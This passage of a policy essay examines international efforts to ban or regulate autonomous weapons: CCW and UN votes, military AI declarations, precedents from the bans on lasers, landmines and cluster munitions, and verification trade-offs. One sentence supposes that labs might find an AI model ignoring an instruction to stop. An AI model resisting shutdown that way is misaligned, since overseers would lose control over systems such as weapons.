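However, the rule may also make support look stronger than it is. A government that expects Russia to block a treaty can speak in favour of one without expecting to be bound by it. Bot Mutiny is inconsistent on this point, perhaps because the governments were. It lists European and NATO states among those willing to accept a new protocol, but it also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that resisted new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had joined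 Brazil's statement in 2025, so they may want negotiations but not a treaty, which a vote would have made them accept or reject.

States outside the convention had even less say. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because several non-members had been excluded from the negotiations. Løvold concludes that governments serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as earlier campaigns did with landmines and cluster munitions.

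### The votes in the General Assembly

No single government can block a resolution in the General Assembly. Austria has sponsored one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored one on military AI since 2024.

| Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
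| Military AI, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The vote totals on the autonomous weapons resolution hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but some states changed their votes. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that abstained. In 2025 the United States, which had voted in favour the year before, voted against, as did Israel and Burundi. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shift partly to the change of administration in Washington and to rising tension between states. The United States also changed sides on military AI.

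The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on each resolution first. Support there for the resolution on autonomous weapons fell from 161 states in 2024 to 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). It apparently recovered in 2026, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small differences in these totals mean little, because some delegations miss a vote. The total rose by five between the two votes in 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded a yes the second time, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

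A vote in favour is also a weak sign of support for a ban. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", which a government could accept while hoping for a voluntary text. It was also milder than the 2024 resolution, since it only encouraged further exchanges, while the earlier one arranged two days of consultations in New York. The 96 states that attended those consultations in May 2025 could discuss matters that the Geneva talks mostly leave out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the danger that armed groups will acquire them.

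### Declarations on responsible military AI

Governments that reject a treaty can still sign a voluntary declaration, and for a while many did. In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Israel and Austria. China, Russia, India and Brazil had not.

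The declaration covers all military uses of AI and bans none. Its signatories agree to use AI in line with international law, test it throughout its life, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Most of these practices are familiar to engineers at civilian AI companies. The declaration is probably the best example so far of civilian methods spreading to armed forces, though as good practice rather than as bans.

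The REAIM summits produced similar texts. About sixty countries endorsed those from the first two summits, in The Hague and Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the outcome document. China supported the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. The United States supported both but declined to endorse the third.

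Horowitz and Kahn blame the reluctance of 25 or so governments to sign on the upheaval in relations between the United States and its allies. They argue that a country unsure of its relationship with the United States hesitates to sign principles that the United States might oppose. These governments are unlikely to have started objecting to the commitments themselves, which Horowitz and Kahn describe as mostly common sense, such as using AI in ways that comply with humanitarian law. They want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the summits anyway, and to take over some of the training and advice that states used to exchange under the American declaration.

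The refusal also weakens the American case in Geneva, where the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty, nine months after it had turned down a voluntary text.

### Why governments object

Governments that object to a ban most often argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. If a drone can't tell a farmer from a soldier, a commander who sends it into a village already breaks the law. On this view, a treaty would either repeat the law or forbid weapons that commanders could use lawfully. Russia made this argument in November, and several other military powers agreed.

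The majority replied that the drafters of these laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The disagreement is over whether the law requires a person to judge each attack, or only requires the attack to meet certain standards, however the attacker arrives at it. The first reading makes many autonomous weapons illegal already, and a treaty would make that clear. Under the second, a sufficiently accurate machine is lawful, and only a new rule could forbid it. This is awkward for those who say no new law is needed, because they would have to concede that current law would allow a machine to choose whom to kill.

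Some objections are more openly about military advantage. Jurist reports that Russia cited its own working paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against the interests of national defence. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Hiebert also describes a January 2026 memo in which the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI.

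After the memo, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic said it could not yet guarantee that such weapons would spare civilians and friendly soldiers if they used its models. In late February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors, and quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI to supply models instead.

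Others fear that rivals would cheat. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress and president, opposed a global ban partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. The fear is reasonable, since an army can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software, and a state that kept its word might learn of this only in battle. But it is a weaker reason to prefer voluntary norms, because rivals can break those just as secretly, although a state that has kept a voluntary norm can abandon it more easily than a ban.

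India has called a binding treaty premature. In 2023 it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the subject belonged in the CCW, where India, like every other party, has a veto.

### China's two categories

China says that it supports a ban, but it would ban very little. In a working paper for the CCW's experts in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

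- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, meaning a person can suspend them at any time and they can comply with humanitarian law.

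If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, China's definition covers almost nothing. The drone that selects a vehicle on a stretch of road and steers into it would not be banned if its operator had a button to call it off, even if the operator had no time to press it. It would also not be banned if its software stayed the same after training. An army has little use for a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that no one can stop, so China could accept this ban without giving up anything it wants.

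Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous and doubts that it restrains anyone. He cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. They found prototypes of AI that could pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These prototypes don't prove that China is insincere, because its definition permits them, but they mean that its willingness to accept a protocol in November 2026 can't count as support for the protocol that Austria or Brazil wants.

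### Comparing the two records

The table compares eleven states. For civilian AI, it uses three voluntary texts: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the February 2025 Paris summit, and the Paris declaration of November 2026. Its third column lists only abstentions on and votes against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| State | Civilian AI | Objections in UN votes, 2024 and 2025 | Binding rule on autonomous weapons |
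|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 2023, but neither Paris text | Against in 2025 | Opposes; prefers voluntary norms |
| China | Signed in 2023 and 2025, not in 2026 | Abstained twice | Open to a protocol; wants a very narrow ban |
| Russia | Signed neither the 2023 nor the 2025 text | Against twice | Opposes even negotiations |
| United Kingdom | Signed in 2023 and 2026, not in 2025 | None | Prefers a non-binding text |
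| France | Signed all three | None | Ready to negotiate; reportedly prefers a non-binding text |
| Japan | Signed all three | None | Prefers a non-binding text |
| India | Signed in 2023 and 2025 | Abstained in 2024 | Considers it premature |
| Israel | Signed in 2023, not in 2025 | Abstained, then against | Opposes |
| Brazil | Signed in 2023 and 2025 | None | Among the leading supporters |
| Austria | Signed in 2025; the EU signed in 2023 | None | Among the leading supporters |
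| Pakistan | Did not sign in 2023 | None | Supports |

Eight of these states signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own name, but only Brazil among them clearly wants a strong binding rule. Two of the three that did not sign, Austria and Pakistan, also want one. Taken at face value, this would mean that agreeing on civilian safety makes a government less likely to support a ban.

That would be a mistake, because Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley. It wanted the countries that mattered most for advanced AI, apart from Russia, and many of those also have strong armed forces and arms industries. The technological strength that got them invited also gives them reason to want autonomous weapons. A small country that makes neither advanced AI nor drones was unlikely to be invited and has little to lose from a ban. Comparing eleven states chosen for their prominence can't separate the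 effect of signing from that of technological strength, but the table gives no sign that signing a civilian agreement makes a government more likely to support a ban.

Strength isn't the whole explanation either. India and Pakistan are hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons. India signed the Bletchley Declaration and resists a treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas Pakistan did not sign and wants a treaty. India has the larger economy and a far larger software industry, so it would expect to win a race to build autonomous weapons. A ban that applied to both countries would therefore suit Pakistan. A government's position may depend more on what it expects its rivals to build than on how strong it is.

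The European Union allows a better comparison, because its members share the same civilian law, the AI Act, but split over autonomous weapons in 2024. Austria sponsored the resolution on these weapons, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained. All five border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and they could see from the war next door how useful drones are to an outnumbered army. But Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU member, did not abstain, and it joined Brazil's call for negotiations in 2025. By then only Poland was still abstaining, although the war had not ended. The milder wording of the second resolution may have helped persuade the others.

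Civilian and military positions did move together in one country, the United States. Under President Joe Biden it signed at Bletchley, launched the Political Declaration, endorsed the Seoul text and voted for both UN resolutions in 2024. Under Trump it has refused both Paris texts and the one from A Coruña, voted against both UN resolutions and objected to the UN's scientific panel. This record is consistent with carry-over from civilian to military agreements, but a simpler explanation is that the new administration distrusts all international limits on AI and so withdrew from both kinds at once.

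Russia took different positions on military and civilian AI within a few days. On 21 November it refused to let the CCW's experts "negotiate". The following week a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and that the United States and the European Union objected. The EU therefore opposed a text in favour of civilian AI governance, although its own civilian rules are among the world's strictest.

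Russia's motives for proposing its draft UN resolution on AI had little to do with testing models. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). The draft covered only non-military uses, so Russia could defend the UN's role in AI without accepting any limit on its weapons.

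## What makes a weapon ban hold, and does the language of safety help?

Weapon bans tend to hold when armed forces can manage without the weapon and everyone can tell what the rule forbids. Autonomous weapons meet neither condition well. AI safety evidence can strengthen the case for a ban by showing how such weapons might fail, but it can also weaken the case, because a government can promise to fix the failures and keep the weapons.

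### How a practice becomes forbidden

A prohibition regime is the set of rules, institutions and stigma that keep a forbidden practice rare. *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) examines the regimes against piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and other practices. The blog post *Nadelman* (2008) quotes his account of how most of them developed. At first, most societies accept the practice under certain conditions, and states often take part in it. Legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners then redefine it as an evil, and later press every state to outlaw it. If they succeed, criminal laws and police action spread through much of the world, and in some cases the practice becomes rare.

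Nadelmann argues that commitment and money aren't enough to make a ban work if the practice is hard to police. Almost every country outlaws cocaine, for example, but smugglers can hide it and the trade continues. Software that lets a drone choose its own targets is even easier to hide. And the likely offenders are governments, which would have to enforce the ban on their own armed forces.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a norm spreads between governments. Campaigners first persuade a few governments, which adopt the norm for domestic political reasons. Once enough have joined, a "norm cascade" begins, and others follow under international pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that leaders may follow even if nobody at home demands it, because they want approval and don't want to stand out. Eventually governments take the norm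 for granted.

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, put the tipping point at about a third of all states, including influential ones. They counted only 30 that supported a ban on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states in November 2026, about half of the world's governments, but that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating binding rules.

Stigma can make a norm much stronger, though it isn't obvious why some weapons acquire it. In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (1995) asked why chemical weapons stand out as morally illegitimate, and looked for the answer in the meanings people attached to them over time, such as the idea that they were "uncivilized". Nina Tannenwald similarly argued that a taboo helped keep American leaders from using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, such as North Vietnam, since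 fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain their restraint.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the American think tank CNAS, argues that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. Syria's government, for instance, used gas against its own people, who could not respond in kind. This explanation and Tannenwald's both predict restraint between equals, and they differ only when the victim can't retaliate. American restraint in Vietnam fits Tannenwald's, while the Syrian attacks fit Scharre and Lamberth's. Neither gives much reason to expect restraint from a state that has autonomous weapons when its enemy does not, because the weapons have no long history of stigma and the enemy could not respond in kind.

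Campaigners can give a new norm some of the stigma attached to an old one. In a 1998 article on landmines, Price called this "grafting", or tying a new demand to a standard that people already accept. E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War* describes how campaigners connected landmines to the established rule against attacking civilians. The connection was easy to see because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. A few years later, campaigners described cluster munitions as "de facto landmines". If civilian safety norms are to help bring about a ban on autonomous weapons, campaigners would probably have to graft the ban onto the accepted expectation that people test AI and can stop it.

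### The conditions for a successful ban

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They found that success depends on whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility). Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror, which can come from the wounds it causes, the danger to civilians or the risk that it will destabilise a crisis. A limit is feasible if states can agree on a clear line, obey it in battle and tell whether others are obeying it. It also helps if only a few states need to cooperate.

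A weapon's military value matters most in whether a ban on it holds, but it doesn't decide every case. States with nuclear weapons keep them because nothing else is as powerful, even though they are far more horrible than gas. Gas has military value too, because the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them less effective. Most states have still given it up.

Complete bans have a better record than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to limit how submarines could attack merchant ships and to protect undefended cities from bombing. Both efforts collapsed in war, partly because armed forces found the rules impractical. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference to compliance.

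Scharre and Lamberth apply their conditions to military AI in general. Applied to autonomous weapons in particular, the conditions give a fairly poor result.

| Condition | What favours a ban | How autonomous weapons fare |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Armed forces can do without the weapon | Poorly: they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the link to the operator |
| Perceived horror | The weapon is unusually cruel or can't spare civilians | Mixed: many people find the idea repellent, but the wounds are ordinary |
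| Clarity | One simple line | Poorly: states still disagree about what human control requires |
| Ability to comply | Soldiers can obey the rule in battle | Mixed: a person can approve each target until communications fail or attacks come too quickly |
| Ability to check | Rivals can detect a breach | Poorly: the software is invisible from outside |
| Number of states | Only a few need to agree | Poorly: many states can build such weapons |

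Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, reached a similar conclusion from a longer list of factors. She combined her research with that of Sean Watts, another legal scholar, to identify twelve that make a successful ban more likely. Only one, the engagement of campaign groups, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She thought these weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which earlier authorities had failed to ban, than with blinding lasers.

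More governments support binding rules now than when Crootof wrote, so another of her factors, state commitment, looks somewhat better. But she also argues that it matters which states join. A ban would be hard to call successful if nearly every country accepted it except those that make or use the weapon.

These lists are useful for comparing weapons, but military value is less fixed than they imply. Generals once considered landmines indispensable. During the campaign against landmines, studies found that the weapons had little effect on the outcome of wars, which made it easier for governments to give them up. Similar studies of autonomous weapons could help a ban, or they could show that the weapons are as valuable as their makers hope.

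### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had introduced them on the battlefield. Diplomats had first discussed the subject in the 1970s, but they treated lasers as one of several "future weapons", which seemed less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland began to pursue a ban in 1986, and from 1989 to 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts.

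Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) recounts the arguments for the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross warned that these weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so terrorists and repressive governments would soon have them, and rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had them. The Red Cross also showed the public photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which linked the new norm to the old taboo against gas.

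The United States at first opposed a ban, then became one of its leading supporters and adopted a national policy against using the weapons. Governments still disagreed about what to prohibit. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons designed to blind. Rosert and Sauer report that the American position prevailed in a closed meeting.

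The protocol therefore prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they also have other combat functions. Armed forces can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, destroy an enemy's sensors or dazzle people temporarily. If a range finder accidentally blinds a soldier, its user hasn't broken the rule. No state, including those that never joined the protocol, has used the prohibited weapons in war.

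Human Rights Watch considers this a good model for autonomous weapons. A ban could apply to one use of autonomy and leave self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones alone. It would restrict research only on technology that was useful exclusively for the banned weapons or that developers explicitly intended for them. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that autonomous weapons could transform warfare in a way that blinding lasers would not have, but argues that this makes an early ban more urgent.

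Crootof replies that a weapon's power to transform warfare also makes states less willing to give it up. Armed forces lost little when they gave up blinding lasers, because a laser that temporarily dazzles the enemy often serves the same purpose. They have no comparable substitute for an autonomous weapon that must respond faster than a person can. Crootof seems right about states' reluctance, though her argument doesn't show that a ban would be undesirable.

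The protocol's focus on design would also be harder to apply to software. A company could in good faith design a drone to wait for an operator's approval, and an army could later remove that step. Diplomats would have to ban using such a drone to choose human targets, as well as ban drones designed for that purpose.

The laser ban has another weakness. The Red Cross argued that people could not recover from blindness, but doctors have since made progress in treating it. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, an article on the law and security website Just Security, criticises the ban for relying on the science of its time. It also calls it odd that the law forbids lasers that blind people but allows lasers that burn them to death. A ban on autonomous weapons would be open to the first criticism if the case for it relied mainly on the mistakes that today's AI makes.

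### Landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's members first tried to make landmines safer for civilians. Their 1980 protocol restricted where armies could place mines and required fences or warning signs in some places. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

Only 14 states supported a complete ban on anti-personnel mines at the CCW's first review conference, which opened in 1995. The parties instead amended the protocol in 1996 to distinguish "dumb" mines from "smart" ones, which deactivate themselves after a time. Supporters of a ban thought this too weak. Canada invited governments to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997.

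The negotiators' rules prevented opponents from blocking or weakening the text. They could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part but tried to weaken the treaty and did not join. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 94 states signed the resulting treaty in 2008.

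The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions each have a simple main rule, with exceptions in the definitions. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, but the landmine treaty doesn't cover mines that vehicles set off, and the cluster munitions treaty exempts several types of shell and bomb. Scharre and Lamberth think the simple wording helped to stigmatise the weapons, while the exceptions made it possible for governments to agree.

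By 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines from their stocks. The treaty also affected some countries that didn't join. In 2014 the United States promised not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Petrova, a political scientist, argues that the great powers' opposition helped these norms spread, because without those powers in the negotiations, the states and campaigners leading the effort could shape the treaties themselves.

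War has since weakened both treaties. Russia used landmines and cluster munitions in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The United States, which belongs to neither treaty, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty. All five except Finland had abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. A ban can thus persuade countries to destroy weapons they don't expect to need, but those countries may still want them back when a neighbour becomes dangerous.

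### A treaty made outside the CCW

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns each left the CCW after one failed attempt. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons stayed longer, through the review conferences of 2016 and 2021, and governments then weakened a third mandate in 2026.

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners not to leave the CCW yet, because the campaign had too few supporters and no government willing to lead as Canada and Norway had done. They suggested pressing the CCW to vote by majority, since the convention doesn't strictly require consensus. The campaign now has more supporters, and governments such as Austria's could lead it. Majority voting also wouldn't bind Russia, which could refuse to join the protocol just as it could ignore a treaty made elsewhere.

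A separate treaty could still ban transfers, as the landmine treaty does, so that members could not buy or sell autonomous weapons. A company that exports drones might have to offer versions that wait for a person's approval. Members could also refuse to take part in operations where allies use autonomous weapons. A clear rule might gradually create the stigma that these weapons lack. But the effect on the largest armed forces would probably be small, because they buy from their own industries and would face other armies whose governments had not signed.

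Landmine campaigners also had photographs of victims and hospital records of their injuries. Autonomous weapons don't cause distinctive wounds, so their victims may look the same as people killed by a drone with a human pilot. Investigators would have to establish whether a person or the weapon chose the target before campaigners could cite a death as evidence.

### Reliable weapons or forbidden weapons?

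Most civilian safety norms are meant to make AI reliable enough to use, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would apply no matter how reliable the weapons were. If drones with human operators killed ten civilians in every thousand strikes and autonomous drones killed six, the autonomous drones would be better on safety grounds alone, but a ban would still forbid them.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that governments often act once they recognise an extreme risk, and that efforts to build safeguards may lack urgency without a shared understanding of the danger. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, though President Nixon's belief that the weapons had little use also helped bring it about. Civilian testing could help build a shared understanding of AI's dangers. If laboratories in rival countries found that the same model ignored an instruction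 to stop, their governments would have a common reason not to let it control weapons.

Cluster munitions show how evidence about reliability can support a ban. A cluster bomb leaves little danger behind if its submunitions almost always explode on landing, but 5 to 15% or more of many common types failed to explode. During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, the United States and Britain reportedly dropped about 380,000 submunitions. Scharre and Lamberth calculate that even a 5% failure rate would have left nearly 20,000 unexploded on the ground. Governments that had hoped for a technical solution could see how dangerous the existing weapons were.

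But the same treaty shows how a safety argument can keep some weapons legal. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic features to destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to allow it. A government could similarly argue that a well-tested autonomous drone is an improvement on ordinary artillery.

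Critics of "responsible use" fear that passing a test can make a weapon more acceptable to generals and voters. Declarations on responsible military AI also give governments something to sign when they don't want a treaty, and the diplomats who negotiate them have less time to work on a ban. Some lawyers prefer regulation to a ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a Yale Law Journal article, recommends the 1996 landmine protocol as a model, although landmine campaigners had rejected that protocol as inadequate.

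The landmine record only partly supports the critics. The rules on "smart" mines didn't prevent a ban, which followed a year later, and disappointment with the rules made campaigners more determined. But the rules did make it easier for the minority of states outside the treaty to defend their position. The United States, for example, could point to its self-deactivating mines as a responsible alternative.

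Voluntary declarations don't always distract governments from a treaty. Austria endorsed the American declaration on responsible military AI and still leads the call for binding rules. The United States later refused to endorse even the voluntary text from the A Coruña summit, so the availability of a milder option can't be the only reason it opposes a treaty. The risk is probably greatest for governments such as Japan's, which support the declarations and would prefer a non-binding text on autonomous weapons too.

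### The argument from human dignity

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners against relying too heavily on the argument that these weapons endanger civilians. They agree that today's machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters. But the argument would no longer apply if engineers solved this problem, however unlikely that seems. It might also lead only to restrictions, such as a rule confining the weapons to the high seas, where there are few civilians. And it seems to imply that killing soldiers with autonomous weapons is acceptable.

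They would put human dignity first instead. On this view, a machine reduces the person it attacks to a data point and does not understand what it means to take a life. This objection applies to attacks on soldiers as well as civilians, however accurate the machine is. People should therefore make every decision to kill.

One objection is that the victim is equally dead whether or not a human decided to kill. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death without a deliberate human decision is arbitrary, and that it also matters for the society that kills, because citizens may lose touch with what their armed forces do if no soldier has to bear responsibility for killing. Another objection is that dignity has no agreed definition. They reply that lawyers already work with vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. Critics also say that the CCW deals with the law of war, where dignity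 has little place. Rosert and Sauer point out that governments can discuss the subject in other UN bodies.

These are good replies, but they don't settle how specific a human decision must be. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it. The operator of an autonomous drone also chooses an area and a type of target. To condemn the drone and not the shell, supporters of the dignity argument have to explain why letting a machine choose among possible victims is worse than firing a shell that makes no choice. They could say that the gunner has judged that particular trench, while the operator may not know whom the drone will find.

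The argument is hardest to accept if the machine kills fewer civilians. In the earlier example, keeping human operators means four more civilian deaths in every thousand strikes. Someone who believes that delegating the decision is wrong in itself may accept this, but many people won't. Supporters of a ban can also question the comparison. If autonomous drones were so cheap and safe for the attacker that an army carried out two thousand strikes instead of one thousand, they would kill twelve civilians, compared with ten under human operators. This reply doesn't depend on dignity, and better target recognition alone wouldn't answer it.

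Appeals to dignity may persuade the public more than they persuade generals. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control over weapons in war. Those surveys date from 2013 and 2018, and they don't show how people would answer if their own country were losing a war.

### Could human control connect the two?

In their 2020 article, Rosert and Sauer also advised campaigners to demand a legal duty of human control instead of a "ban". Autonomy is a function that an army can add to many weapons and switch on or off, unlike landmines, which are a category of weapon. Diplomats could spend years trying to define the forbidden category, whereas a duty of control would apply to every weapon. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also sounds like science fiction and lets opponents call the talks premature.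 In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer also supports a binding duty but acknowledges that it is hard to achieve in the CCW.

A duty of human control over weapons resembles the human oversight that civilian norms already require, but the civilian requirement usually has a different purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, human oversight of high-risk systems is meant to reduce risks. If a system becomes safe enough, there is less reason to keep a person in charge. Regulators in several American cities have let taxis operate without a driver on this basis. A military rule copied from such norms might let armies remove the operator once a weapon passed its tests.

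The closest civilian parallels to a ban are rules that apply no matter how reliable the system is. The AI Act forbids certain kinds of social scoring even if the scores are accurate. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. Someone whose loan application a bank automatically refuses can invoke this right without proving that the program made a mistake. Campaigners who want to use civilian law as the basis for banning autonomous weapons would do better to start from these rules than from testing standards, though they would still have to persuade governments to extend the rules to war.

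## Could a ban on military AI be checked with methods from civilian AI safety?

Methods from civilian AI safety could help governments check limits on training very large models, but they could do much less to check a ban on autonomous weapons. Whether a drone breaks such a ban may depend on a few lines of software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors who examined that software closely would also learn things that could help their own armed forces defeat the drone.

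### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom prove that they are keeping an arms control agreement by letting rivals look wherever they like. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. For example, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also find out how soldiers guard it and what else is there.

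Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watching state relies only on its own spies and satellites, an agreement can hold when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance in each round that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total value the agreement saves by preventing conflict or an arms race. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ is again the discount factor. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

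Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 5 and k is 0.2. If secret arming has a 20% chance of success in each round, the watching state needs about a 24% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 40%, the state needs about an 81% chance of detecting it. A weapon that an army can acquire quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring than one that takes years to build.

A state that admits inspectors makes its own cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve its rival's chances in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon was.

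Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could watch the work. Checking limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors to visit bases and factories. Britain resisted inspections, partly because it feared exposing how far its military stocks had fallen.

The same trade-off contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so a thorough inspection would have helped his enemies. Senior American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

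Engineers can sometimes make the trade-off between verification and secrecy less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then concluded that it could not let Soviet inspectors do the same in America. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used a sensor outside a factory to show whether a missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

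Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe neutron detectors used under the same treaty to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. They point out that AI has no comparable physical measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

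### Which technologies have states managed to limit?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined why this trade-off is worse for some dual-use technologies than for others. They focused on two features they call distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

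Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap, suits many tasks and leads to advances in other products. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn about surveillance, communications and many commercial products, whereas inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

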